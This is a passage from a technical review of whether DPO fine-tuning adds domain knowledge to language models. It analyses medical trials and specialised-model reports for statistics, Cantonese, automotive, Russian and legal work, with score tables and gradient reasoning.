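DPO raised scores substantially in every row. With 50 questions per article, the full method scored up to 0.68 on new questions, compared with 0.46 without DPO. But without continued pretraining, SFT and DPO together never exceeded 0.32, little more than the 0.26 from SFT alone. Gold answers in preference pairs were evidently a poor substitute for repeated exposure to the articles. Each score rests on only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Yamamoto and Kawahara also did not equalise the amount of computation.

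In the later paper, they attribute PASTA's success to most of its rejected answers being wrong. That fits the first round, where the model got 62% or 71% of the sampled questions wrong after SFT. It fits less well in the second round with 500 questions per article, where 59% of the answers were already correct and DPO still raised accuracy to 0.91. SFT may help explain this. It had just taught the model to answer in the style of the gold answers, so correct answers should have differed less from them, and wherever the two were identical the gradient cancelled. The QuALITY and AToKE experiments had no separate SFT stage.

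The worked examples suggest that DPO mostly removed invented additions. When asked which three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze topped a chart in Thailand, the model named all three correctly after SFT but added that one had been number one for six consecutive weeks, which the article does not say. The grader marked the answer wrong. After DPO, the model gave only the three titles. However, training lowered the model's score on a Japanese test of general conversation from 4.42 to 4.21 after two rounds and to 3.81 after seven.

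*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) also found that DPO's effect depended on continued pretraining, in this case with DPO as part of the usual post-training and not aimed at particular facts. Without continued pretraining on newer text, DPO did not change the scores of OLMo2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on questions about events before and after their training cutoffs. After continued pretraining, DPO raised OLMo2-7B's scores and slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's. If a new method trains on text that contains the missing facts while the DPO baseline receives only preference pairs, the comparison mainly measures how much that text helps.

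## Comparative trials in medicine

Clinical researchers who test DPO rarely control which facts a model has stored. They usually take an existing model, train it on medical preference pairs and compare its scores before and after. Three such studies seem to disagree. In one, DPO clearly improved exam answers. In another, it raised most exam scores by only a point or two. In the third, it made nursing notes more like expert ones but did not significantly change a measure named after a knowledge test. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups gave their models different tasks, built their preference pairs differently and scored the results in different ways.

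### Exam questions, triage and summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with fewer than 5,000 training examples per task. For each task, they picked the best SFT model on a development set, trained it further with DPO, and tested the original, SFT and DPO models on a separate test set. Both stages used the same preferred answers, so the rejected answers were the only new data in the DPO stage.

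The exam questions came from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. Savage and colleagues kept the questions on diagnosis and treatment and removed the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. For triage, one physician read messages from patients of Stanford clinics and decided whether each was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The classification task was to distinguish patients with a urinary tract infection from patients who only had white blood cells in their urine. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries of hospital discharge notes and also rated the results.

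The table gives scores for the original model, the model after SFT, and the model after DPO, in that order. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds.

| Task and measure | Rejected answer | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, accuracy | A wrong option from the same question, chosen at random | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
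| Physician or assistant, F1 | The choice the physician did not make | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Urgent or not, F1 | The choice the physician did not make | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Urinary infection or not, F1 | The other diagnosis | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Summaries, rating from 1 to 5 | A summary by Llama 2 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

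For both models, DPO significantly improved on SFT in exam accuracy, summaries and the choice between physician and assistant. (Mistral's score on that choice after SFT is 0.52 in the abstract but 0.58 in the results section.) Urgency triage improved only in Llama 3, and classification improved in neither model. The exam result is the most relevant to domain-specific competence. At least two physicians marked every exam answer, and they agreed on 97.2% of the questions. On the 410-question test, Llama 3 answered about 33 more questions correctly with DPO than with SFT, and Mistral about 29 more.

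The summarisation results are much weaker evidence, because DPO may mainly have taught the models GPT-4's style, and GPT-4, as the judge, may favour its own style. The gains over SFT were only 0.13 and 0.10 points on a five-point scale.

### Does contrast teach comprehension?

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens "word-association" reasoning, which is enough for a task with a clear rule. DPO also shows the model wrong answers, and they think this contrast lets it recognise more complex patterns and interpret a case more deeply. That would explain why DPO helped with exam questions and triage but not with urinary infections.

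A simpler explanation for the classification result, however, is that SFT had already brought both models to 0.97 or higher, leaving almost no room for DPO to improve them. A task that appears only in the 2024 preprint of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*, is more informative because SFT failed at it. The models had to find the cause of a patient's low blood sodium from three laboratory values, in case descriptions that were otherwise identical. Both original models had an F1 score of 0.18. After DPO, Llama 3 scored 0.27, which was not a significant improvement, and Mistral scored 0.16. If the score is an average over the three equally common diagnoses, a model that always gave the same diagnosis would score about 0.17. Of all the tasks, this one came closest to requiring a new skill, and the models did not learn it from 700 training examples with contrasting answers.

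Triage raises another problem for the explanation. When there are only two possible labels, naming the right one already identifies the wrong one, so the rejected answer contains no new information. The gradients show the same thing. Suppose the labels differ in one token and the model gives them probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$ that add up to 1. With $e_w$ and $e_l$ marking the logits of the right and the wrong label, as before, an SFT step pushes the logits in the direction

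$$e_w-(p_w e_w+p_l e_l)=p_l\,(e_w-e_l)$$

and a DPO step pushes them in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(e_w-e_l)$$

SFT and DPO push the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the push. SFT's push is proportional to the probability of the wrong label, so it fades once the model is confidently right. If that probability falls from 0.10 to 0.01, SFT's push shrinks by a factor of ten. The same change raises the margin by about 2.4, which at β = 0.1 reduces DPO's push only from 0.050 to 0.044. DPO therefore keeps training on messages that the model already triages correctly. In this idealised case, any advantage over SFT comes from how strongly and how long each example affects the model, not from the contrast between right and wrong labels.

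More SFT might therefore have produced some of the same gains. Savage and colleagues chose the number of training steps by looking for the point where the validation error levelled off, which makes it less likely that SFT stopped too early, but they did not train a control model with additional SFT in place of DPO. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful comparison, on models that also process images. It reports separate searches for the best SFT and DPO settings, and a test with different numbers of epochs to confirm that longer training did not explain the gains.

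The exam result also leaves open whether the models gained knowledge or made better use of what they had, because nobody measured which of the relevant facts the original models had stored. The test questions were new, but a model could have learned something useful from the training answers, since some may cover the same diseases and drugs. However, SFT had already used all the preferred answers. The DPO stage added only the information that a particular wrong option was wrong, which makes a large gain in stored knowledge less plausible.

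The original scores also suggest that accuracy depended on more than medical knowledge. Llama 3 answered 7% of the questions correctly and Mistral 22%, although the same Llama model scored higher than Mistral on MMLU in Meng and colleagues' tests. Llama 3 may have had the knowledge to answer many of the questions but failed to give a definite answer, or replied in a form the graders could not accept. If so, learning to give a short, definite diagnosis would raise its score without adding any medical knowledge.

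### Similar experiments with different results

In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) tested a new reinforcement learning method against a DPO baseline set up in nearly the same way. They too turned MedQA into open-ended questions and used random wrong options as the rejected answers. The table gives the share of 500 test questions that each model answered correctly, according to an automatic scorer.

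| Model | Original | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |

DPO improved on every original model but beat SFT only in the weakest one. Tanna and Jindal argue that a random wrong option teaches little to a model with strong medical knowledge, because the model can easily rule it out. A near miss, such as a drug from the right class that is wrong for this patient, would teach it more. This is a plausible reason to expect larger gains in weak models, but the experiment is only rough evidence for it. Each DPO score comes from a single run, and Tanna and Jindal do not specify whether DPO started from the SFT model. The scores are also inconsistent. An exact match should count as a perfect overlap of words, so average overlap cannot be lower than the share of exact matches, yet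 Phi-3-mini's average overlap after DPO was only 0.143.

DPO after SFT can also make a model much worse at some tasks. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained an 8-billion-parameter biomedical model on hospital records and tested it on 821 further cases. DPO made little difference when the model chose from fixed lists. Accuracy on the type of fertility treatment rose from 73.8% to 75.0%, while accuracy on the drug regimen fell from 63.7% to 60.9%. But for the initial diagnosis, which the model wrote as free text, the share of answers containing at least one correct diagnosis fell from 87.5% to 41.3%.

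The preference pairs may explain why. Liu and colleagues selected training cases mainly by whether the SFT model had made mistakes in the treatment fields. Their description suggests that they used that model's answers as the rejected ones. If so, most of the rejected answers contained an acceptable diagnosis, which was also the problem in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments. Training for two epochs instead of one lowered accuracy on the type of treatment to 12%.

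### MedLLM

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, examined how DPO affects a model with only 0.1 billion parameters, about one eightieth the size of Llama 3 8B. They trained it from scratch on general web text, continued pretraining on roughly 1.6 billion tokens of medically relevant text, and then applied SFT and DPO separately for each benchmark. To build the preference pairs, they paired the correct answer to each training question with each incorrect one.

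The tests took the answer option with the highest log-probability as the model's choice, so the model did not have to write anything. This removes most of the influence of format and length, and it measures almost exactly what DPO trains, namely whether the right option is more likely than the wrong ones.

MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA contains yes/no/maybe questions about a research abstract included in the prompt. The MMLU results cover only its medical subjects, on which Rahman and colleagues tested the model they had trained for MedMCQA. The last column shows each change as a number of questions.

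| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 33.9% | 34.9% | about 42 of 4,183 |
| MedQA | 26.6% | 28.1% | about 19 of 1,273 |
| PubMedQA | 57.9% | 58.2% | 1 or 2 of 500 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.7% | 32.4% | about 50 of 1,862 |

One sentence in the paper reports a slight drop on MMLU, but this is probably a mistake, since both results tables and the discussion of the separate training stages show a rise of 2.7 points. That is the largest rise of the four, even though the model was not trained on any MMLU questions.

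The gain on PubMedQA is well within the random variation, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three seeds. The other three gains exceed their standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points, but the significance tests compare MedLLM with other models, not DPO with SFT. Changes to the earlier training had effects of similar size. Rahman and colleagues' version with less medical pretraining scored 27.8% on MedQA after SFT without DPO, only 0.3 points below the final model.

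The log-probabilities changed more noticeably. The average gap between right and wrong answers grew 5.2-fold, from 0.1037 to 0.5403. Rahman and colleagues call this gap the margin, but they do not subtract the reference model's gap, so it is above zero before DPO begins. They conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and did not supply missing knowledge.

The factor of 5.2 is large mainly because the starting value was so small. A right answer was typically 1.11 times as likely as a wrong one before DPO and 1.72 times as likely afterwards. With β at 0.1, the increase of 0.44 in the log-probability gap lowers a pair's weight in the gradient only from 0.50 to 0.49, so as measured by the DPO loss, the model had barely begun to separate the answers.

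The average gap can also grow without any change in accuracy, which depends only on whether the right answer ranks first. Suppose the right answer leads the closest wrong one by 0.4 and 0.2 on two questions and trails it by 0.1 and 0.2 on two others. If training changes the leads to 1.5 and 1.0 and the deficits to 0.05 and 0.3, the average gap grows from 0.075 to about 0.54, but the model still gets two of the four questions right. Greater confidence in answers that were already correct would produce this pattern, which fits the interpretation of Rahman and colleagues.

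The experiment is a poor test of whether DPO could add knowledge to a larger model, because even continued pretraining added hardly any to this one. During that stage, perplexity on medical text fell from 27.3 to 13.6, so the model became much better at predicting such text. Yet in a test of intermediate versions, average accuracy on three benchmarks only rose from 29.9% to 30.0% over the first 1.26 billion tokens. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the model's size.

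### Rewriting nursing notes

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, gave their model, Mistral-7B, a task that requires much less recall. It had to rewrite an intensive-care nurse's informal note about a patient with heart failure, using clear, professional language. The prompt contained all the facts, so the model needed to understand abbreviations and medical terms but not remember a diagnosis or choose a treatment.

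The training data consisted of 21,210 pairs based on three versions of each note. Fan and colleagues ranked a GPT-written version highest, Mistral's own version next and the original note lowest. The abstract describes the GPT versions as verified by experts, but the limitations section states that no human expert validated the pairs. Either way, the ranking depends on the source of each text, not on a comparison of the facts in each pair. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) criticises this kind of training for medical reports in general because it fails to separate clinical findings from irrelevant differences in wording.

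Fan and colleagues used several automatic measures, most of which compare the model's note with the GPT version. BLEU is based on the share of short word sequences in the model's note that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for notes that are too short. ROUGE works in the other direction and measures how much of the reference reappears in the model's note. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can also recognise synonyms. Perplexity needs no reference. For a note of $T$ tokens, it is

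$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(c_t\mid c_{<t})\Big)$$

where $P(c_t\mid c_{<t})$ is the probability that a scoring model gives to token $c_t$ after the tokens before it. Lower values mean more predictable text, which researchers often treat as a sign of fluency.

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.173 | 0.318 | Yes |
| ROUGE-L | 0.718 | 0.746 | Yes |
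| BERTScore | 0.828 | 0.891 | Yes |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.3 | 14.0 | Yes |
| "MMLU-style" log-loss (lower is better) | 2.145 | 2.098 | No (p = 0.3) |

It would be tempting to conclude from the last row that DPO improved the writing and left medical knowledge unchanged. But despite its name, this loss involves no exam questions and no correct answers. Fan and colleagues define it for a reference note $r$ and a model's note $c$ as

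$$\mathcal{L}(r,c)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|\log P(r_t\mid r_{<t})-\log P(c_t\mid c_{<t})\big|$$

This measures whether the tokens at each position are about equally predictable in the two notes. A note with the wrong oxygen setting can score well if the wrong number is about as predictable as the right one, and a single extra word near the beginning can worsen the score by shifting all later tokens. The reported values also do not quite fit the definition, because the expert notes have a loss of 1.884 and a reference compared with itself should have a loss of zero. The lack of a significant change is therefore not evidence for or against a change in knowledge.

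Word overlap with a reference answer is also an unreliable guide to medical accuracy. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) compared a word-overlap score with clinicians' ratings of the medical knowledge in nine answers. The correlation was weak and non-significant (0.235). Nine answers are too few to be conclusive, but the paper's examples show how the score can fail. A model that correctly diagnosed a rare brain infection scored only 0.20 because it explained its reasoning, while a bare restatement of the reference answer scored 1.0.

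The ratings by clinical experts are better evidence, and they suggest that DPO changed more than style. On a scale from 0 to 100, accuracy rose significantly from 65.2 to 79.6, and completeness rose significantly from 62.8 to 77.3. Structural clarity rose from 83.7 to 89.7, which was not significant. In one case, the original model wrote only that the patient's glucose was elevated, while the DPO model included the exact value and the insulin dose. Accuracy here means faithfulness to the source note, so the result shows better use of information in the prompt.

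Even so, a published example shows why fluent notes need checking. The original note gave an oxygen setting of 50% and a ventilator pressure that staff had reduced to 22. The DPO model wrote that the oxygen had come down from 60% and the pressure from 12 to 7.5. It invented both starting values and replaced the original pressure setting with a different kind of pressure.

### Tasks, pairs and measures compared

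The nursing study is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because its model could improve without knowing any more medicine. That was also possible in Savage and colleagues' summary task and, to a large extent, in triage, where the model had to learn one physician's criteria. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) reports mostly substantial gains among models that received DPO after SFT, in a task where the answers were in the clinical notes. But the researchers applied DPO only to models that already did reasonably well after SFT, so the result does not cover weaker ones. MedLLM hardly improved on PubMedQA, so having the information in the prompt doesn't guarantee a gain.

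The main contrast is between the two sets of MedQA results, where accuracy rose by 7 or 8 points in Savage and colleagues' models and by 1.5 points in MedLLM. Both groups took their rejected answers from the wrong options of the exam questions, so their pairs don't have the large stylistic differences found in the nursing and summary data. Model size is one likely reason for the gap. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has probably stored far more medical facts than one with 0.1 billion, so DPO had more knowledge to bring out.

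The measures differ too. Savage and colleagues' models had to write an answer that physicians would accept, so they could gain by learning how to answer as well as by choosing better diagnoses, while MedLLM could gain only by ranking the options better. Savage and colleagues have published their exam models, so these can be tested the same way as MedLLM, by comparing the log-probabilities of the original answer options. If the SFT and DPO models ranked the right option first equally often, most of the gain on open-ended questions would come from how the models write their answers. If the DPO models also ranked the options better, they would have become better at telling a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

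## Reports from builders of specialised models

Teams that build specialised models usually apply DPO near the end, after continued pretraining and SFT. Some publish scores after each stage, so readers can see what DPO changed. The reports discussed here cover models for statistics, Cantonese, car repair, Russian and law. They are harder to interpret than the medical trials because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, including any damage done to it. In these reports, DPO raised accuracy most in models that SFT had just made worse.

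### Recovering abilities lost in SFT

In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) built a statistics model from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They measured domain knowledge with 287 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for AP Statistics, an introductory college-level course. They used ARC, a set of school science questions, and GSM8K to check whether the model kept its general abilities. SFT on the instruction-tuned Llama raised the AP Statistics score from 37.6% to as much as 41.5% but lowered the GSM8K score by 6 to 14 points.

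The preference data consisted of 2,382 statistics pairs, with both responses written by Google's Gemini model, and 2,393 public mathematics pairs. Zeng and Huang applied DPO to three SFT versions of the instruction-tuned model and to two models they had built from the base Llama, which had no instruction tuning.

| Starting point for DPO | GSM8K (%) | AP Statistics (%) | ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
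| Base, continued pretraining, SFT | 33.9 → 27.9 | 26.1 → 26.5 | 43.5 → 43.3 |
| The same with added instruction tuning | 36.5 → 27.0 | 25.8 → 26.1 | 43.5 → 43.2 |
| Instruct, SFT version 2 | 58.5 → 57.9 | 39.7 → 40.1 | 40.4 → 40.3 |
| Instruct, SFT version 3.3 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 41.5 → 41.5 | 36.8 → 41.1 |
| Instruct, SFT version 3.4 | 54.6 → 59.0 | 41.1 → 41.5 | 40.6 → 41.8 |

DPO never changed the score on the domain test, AP Statistics, by more than one of its 287 questions (0.35 points), whereas SFT had gained up to 11 questions. The changes in general ability were much larger. In version 3.4, DPO added about 58 correct answers on GSM8K, recovering nearly half of the drop caused by SFT. The three models built on the instruction-tuned Llama began DPO up to 5 points apart on GSM8K and finished within 2 points of each other, all still below the original 64.4%.

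Half of the preference pairs were about mathematics, so some of the GSM8K gain may reflect practice in the tested subject. Practice does not explain the gain on ARC, where version 3.3 regained more than 4 of the 7 points it had lost, even though none of the preference pairs were about school science. Both results fit better with the model recovering an ability it already had.

The models built from the base Llama are the exception. DPO lowered their GSM8K scores by 6 and 9.5 points, which left both below the untouched base model's 29.9%. Zeng and Huang suggest that a base model follows instructions too poorly to interpret the preferences. But the version with extra instruction tuning lost more than the one without, which counts against this explanation. These models had never been good at arithmetic, so DPO had no earlier ability to recover. That would explain why their scores didn't rise,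 but not why they fell. Meng and colleagues found similar GSM8K drops after DPO on general chat data.

### The comparison with GRPO

Zeng and Huang conclude that DPO is the better method for their purpose because GRPO was unstable. They ran GRPO in three configurations on SFT version 2. Scores rose by one or two questions on AP Statistics but fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points on GSM8K. In one configuration, the ARC score also fell from 40.4% to 35.3%.

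However, version 2 is the only checkpoint on which Zeng and Huang tried both methods, and DPO achieved little there either, gaining one question on AP Statistics and losing 0.7 points on GSM8K. DPO's best results came from versions 3.3 and 3.4, on which they never tried GRPO. GRPO also used different training data, which combined a separate set of 2,255 statistics examples with GSM8K training problems. Version 2 had already been trained on both sources during SFT, so training on them again may have added little. The experiment supports only the conclusion that DPO did less harm than GRPO to one checkpoint.

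### Repairing a missing reasoning block

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a larger recovery and identify more clearly what went wrong. They adapted two Qwen3 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, with about 3 billion active per token. Continued pretraining on 784 million tokens taught the models about Hong Kong and Cantonese vocabulary. The team then added the difference between the weights of Qwen's chat and base models, a technique called chat-vector merging, to restore instruction following without further training.

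SFT followed, mainly to teach translation and reasoning in Cantonese, and it damaged both models. Qwen3 models write their reasoning in a marked block before the answer. The team omitted reasoning from a quarter of the smaller model's SFT examples to preserve its ability to answer directly. As a result, the model left the block empty in 64.5% of its outputs. The larger model did reason, but about a quarter of its outputs on the benchmark hit the length limit, typically because it kept reconsidering an answer it had already found.

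The team designed the preference pairs to repair the reasoning. Each SFT model generated four answers to every prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated them. A composite score combined Gemini's ratings with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and answer. The team used the highest-scoring eligible answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring of the others as the rejected one. This produced 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger. Only one of the two answers had a reasoning block in 88.1% of the smaller model's pairs and 1.3% of the larger model's.

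The table gives scores on HKCanto-Eval, a collection of multiple-choice tests.

| Category | 8B: merged | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 30B: merged | 30B: SFT | 30B: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 80.0 | 64.2 | 69.2 | 80.7 | 57.8 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (Cantonese) | 77.0 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 80.3 | 64.8 | 62.5 |
| Cultural | 66.7 | 47.6 | 59.5 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| Linguistic | 41.5 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
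| Academic and professional | 82.4 | 54.0 | 71.4 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| Average | 69.5 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 74.4 | 61.9 | 64.2 |

The smaller model's gains of 12 points on cultural questions and 17 on academic and professional ones do not reflect a large increase in domain knowledge, because the merged model had scored higher in every category before SFT. Cheng and colleagues attribute the 10-point rise in the average to the repaired reasoning format. The evidence supports this explanation, since the preference pairs consisted mostly of answers with and without reasoning, and every category improved at once, as one would expect if the model had regained a general way of answering questions.

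In the larger model, the gain was almost entirely on English MMLU, while the other four categories changed by between −2.3 and +0.5 points. Here too, DPO mainly helped the model finish its answers. The share of MMLU outputs that hit the length limit fell from 33.7% to 7.9%.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came next and raised the averages to 62.8 and 73.2. For the larger model, it produced four times the gain from DPO but used roughly eleven times the compute. For the smaller model, DPO added 10 points in 14 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning added fewer than 4 points in 441. DPO had an advantage in this comparison because it came first and fixed the most obvious fault.

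The experiment had no control that received another round of SFT on the chosen answers. The model had learned to leave its reasoning block empty, and 12,000 examples with full blocks might have corrected this without any rejected answers. The smaller model also needed little preference training to tell chosen from rejected answers. After 100 steps, about a seventh of the run, it ranked 98.5% of held-out pairs correctly, and the remaining steps added only 0.7 percentage points. By then the pairs had little weight in the gradient, because DPO gives less weight to pairs with large margins.

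### Instruction following can move in either direction

The DPO stage that repaired the reasoning also made the models much less likely to follow the benchmark prompt's instruction to reply with only the letter of the correct option. The merged model followed it 99% of the time, but this fell to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. On Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3% to 77.4%, and 29 of its 84 answers did not begin with an option letter.

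Cheng and colleagues trace this to their selection rule, which required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one and gave no credit for following formatting instructions. The models learned to write more, even when told not to. The team therefore considers the reported scores after DPO too low by an unknown amount. This means the law result is not good evidence of lost legal knowledge, and DPO may have recovered more of the smaller model's ability than the 10-point gain suggests.

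In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) describe Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter multilingual model with a focus on Russian. They trained it from scratch on about 2.6 trillion tokens, so it is less of a specialist than the other models. For DPO, they took a public preference mixture from the Tulu 3 project and added a small share of their own SFT model's answers as rejected responses. They used a length-normalised loss with β set to 5, which is less extreme than it looks because dividing by length makes the margins much smaller.

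| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 40.7 | 56.2 |
| MMLU | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 23.8 | 24.9 |
| GSM8K | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| MMLU in Russian | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Belebele in Russian (reading comprehension) | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| MERA (15 Russian tasks) | 37.1 | 38.1 |

Gamayun's instruction following improved by 15.5 points, while no other test in the table moved by more than 1.5. In Cheng and colleagues' project, DPO nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer with a single letter when asked. The preference pairs are the most likely reason for the difference. Cheng and colleagues required chosen responses to be longer, which conflicts directly with a request for a single letter. The length-normalised loss may also have helped Gamayun. Neither team varied the pairs and the loss separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

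Gamayun's history also helps explain why its MMLU score did not change. An early version of the base model scored 29.0 on the test, barely above guessing. Adding instruction data to the pretraining mixture raised this to 43.9, which Podolskiy and colleagues attribute largely to the multiple-choice format being difficult for small models. Unlike the smaller Cantonese model, which had just lost its normal way of answering, Gamayun could already handle the format when DPO began, so there was no easy gain left.

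### General preferences in a specialised model

In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025) describe DiagnosticSLM, a 3-billion-parameter model for diagnosing and repairing cars. They first trained Llama 3.2 on 206 million tokens of automotive text, then ran SFT on about 20,000 automotive examples and 52,000 general ones. For DPO they used the general chat pairs of UltraFeedback, with no preference pairs about cars.

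They tested the stages on 876 multiple-choice questions modelled on certification exams for mechanics, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Training of the base model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| General SFT | 30.7 |
| Automotive text, then general SFT | 37.8 |
| Mixed SFT with automotive examples | 38.2 |
| Automotive text, then mixed SFT | 44.4 |
| The same, then DPO | 45.3 |

Training on automotive text added 6 or 7 points, whichever SFT data followed it. DPO added 0.9 points, or about 8 questions. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that preference alignment adds value, but a single score on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and they report only one run. DPO also used more compute than any other training stage, at 144 GPU-hours compared with 118 for the automotive text.

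Even if the gain is real, it may not reflect better knowledge of cars. After training on automotive text alone, the model chose option C for 868 of the 876 questions. The final model spread its choices much more evenly, but it still chose D only 76 times, although D was the correct answer to 185 questions. Kumar and colleagues do not report the distribution before DPO, so some of the 8-question gain could come from a weaker bias towards particular letters. They plan to repeat the DPO stage with automotive preferences, which would be a fairer test of whether DPO can teach the domain.

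### DPO inside a much larger pipeline

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these projects and the hardest to analyse. The team adapted Qwen3.5-397B for work in law, tax and journalism, using continued pretraining, DPO and reinforcement learning. The first stage of DPO used preference data on content along with rehearsal data, a common safeguard against forgetting. The second concentrated on long documents and on agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The team treats DPO as a warm start for reinforcement learning.

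They also trained Snowdon, a version of the same Qwen model with different values. Their account of this realignment covers a form of DPO based on a written constitution, as well as directional ablation, which removes selected directions from a model's internal representations. The table compares the original model with the two finished ones.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
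| Legal tests, average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Tax tests, average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Thomson improved by 5 points in law and 3 in tax, with the largest legal gain on long agentic tasks. It lost 4 points in coding, which Chen and colleagues describe as the only domain with mild forgetting, but their table also shows drops of 2.5 points in factuality and 6.4 in robustness. These scores reflect the whole pipeline, which included continued pretraining on new text and reinforcement learning directly on research tasks, so the legal gains can't be attributed to DPO from these scores.

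Snowdon's results are another reason for caution. About three quarters of Thomson's gain on the general tests comes from the long-context category, and Snowdon's score there rose by almost as much, although its training was meant to change the model's values. Qwen3.6-35B, a far smaller relative of the original model, scored 73.8 on the same test. The original model's low score of 53.0 may therefore reflect some fault in how it answered, which almost any further training would correct.

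### Did DPO take any domain score to a new high?

In the reports that isolate the DPO stage, the large changes were in reasoning format, the ability to finish an answer, instruction following and arithmetic. If DPO had mainly added specialised knowledge, it should sometimes have raised a domain score well above the model's previous best. The next table compares domain scores after DPO with the best scores from any earlier stage of the same project.

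| Model | Domain test | Best earlier score | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatLLaMA | AP Statistics | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| CantoneseLLM v2, 8B | HKCanto-Eval average | 69.5 | 59.2 |
| CantoneseLLM v2, 30B | HKCanto-Eval average | 74.4 | 64.2 |
| DiagnosticSLM | Automotive exam questions | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| Gamayun | MERA | 37.1 | 38.1 |

Only DiagnosticSLM and Gamayun reached a new high, each by about a point. Their gains are too small to show that DPO added knowledge, and better use of existing knowledge would explain them equally well.

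But the reports are also a weak test of whether DPO could raise domain scores, because most of the teams used it for other purposes. The pairs for DiagnosticSLM and Gamayun came from general datasets, and those for the Cantonese models targeted reasoning. Savage and colleagues, whose DPO stage did raise exam scores, built their pairs from exam questions. StatLLaMA is the only one of these projects with pairs written for the domain and a separate measurement of their effect. Its lack of progress in AP Statistics is therefore the most relevant negative result, but it comes from one small model, about 2,400 pairs and 287 questions.

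StatLLaMA's losses from the base-model starting points show that DPO can damage an ability as well as uncover it, and that the condition of the starting model can determine which happens. DPO, apparently with the same preference pairs, changed GSM8K scores by between −9.5 and +4.4 points. Anyone comparing a new method with DPO could therefore make the baseline look strong or useless by choosing the starting checkpoint.

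None of these teams set out to run a controlled experiment on DPO. Cheng and colleagues trained each model size once and lacked the resources to search for better settings. Zeng and Huang also cite limited resources for their small number of runs. Kumar and colleagues updated all the weights during SFT but only a small set of added parameters during DPO, so the two stages differed in training method as well as loss. Podolskiy and colleagues tried several datasets and settings for DPO but published a comparison only for the version they kept. Neither these teams nor Savage and colleagues compared DPO with the same amount of further SFT on the chosen answers.

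## Post-training experiments in which DPO raises reasoning scores

DPO rarely raised the specialised models' domain scores above their previous best. In several general-purpose models, however, it has raised maths and coding scores well above what SFT had achieved, sometimes with training answers no better than the model's own. These results are the best evidence that DPO can change more than style. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) attributes such gains to the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair.

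### Learning from the gap between weak answers

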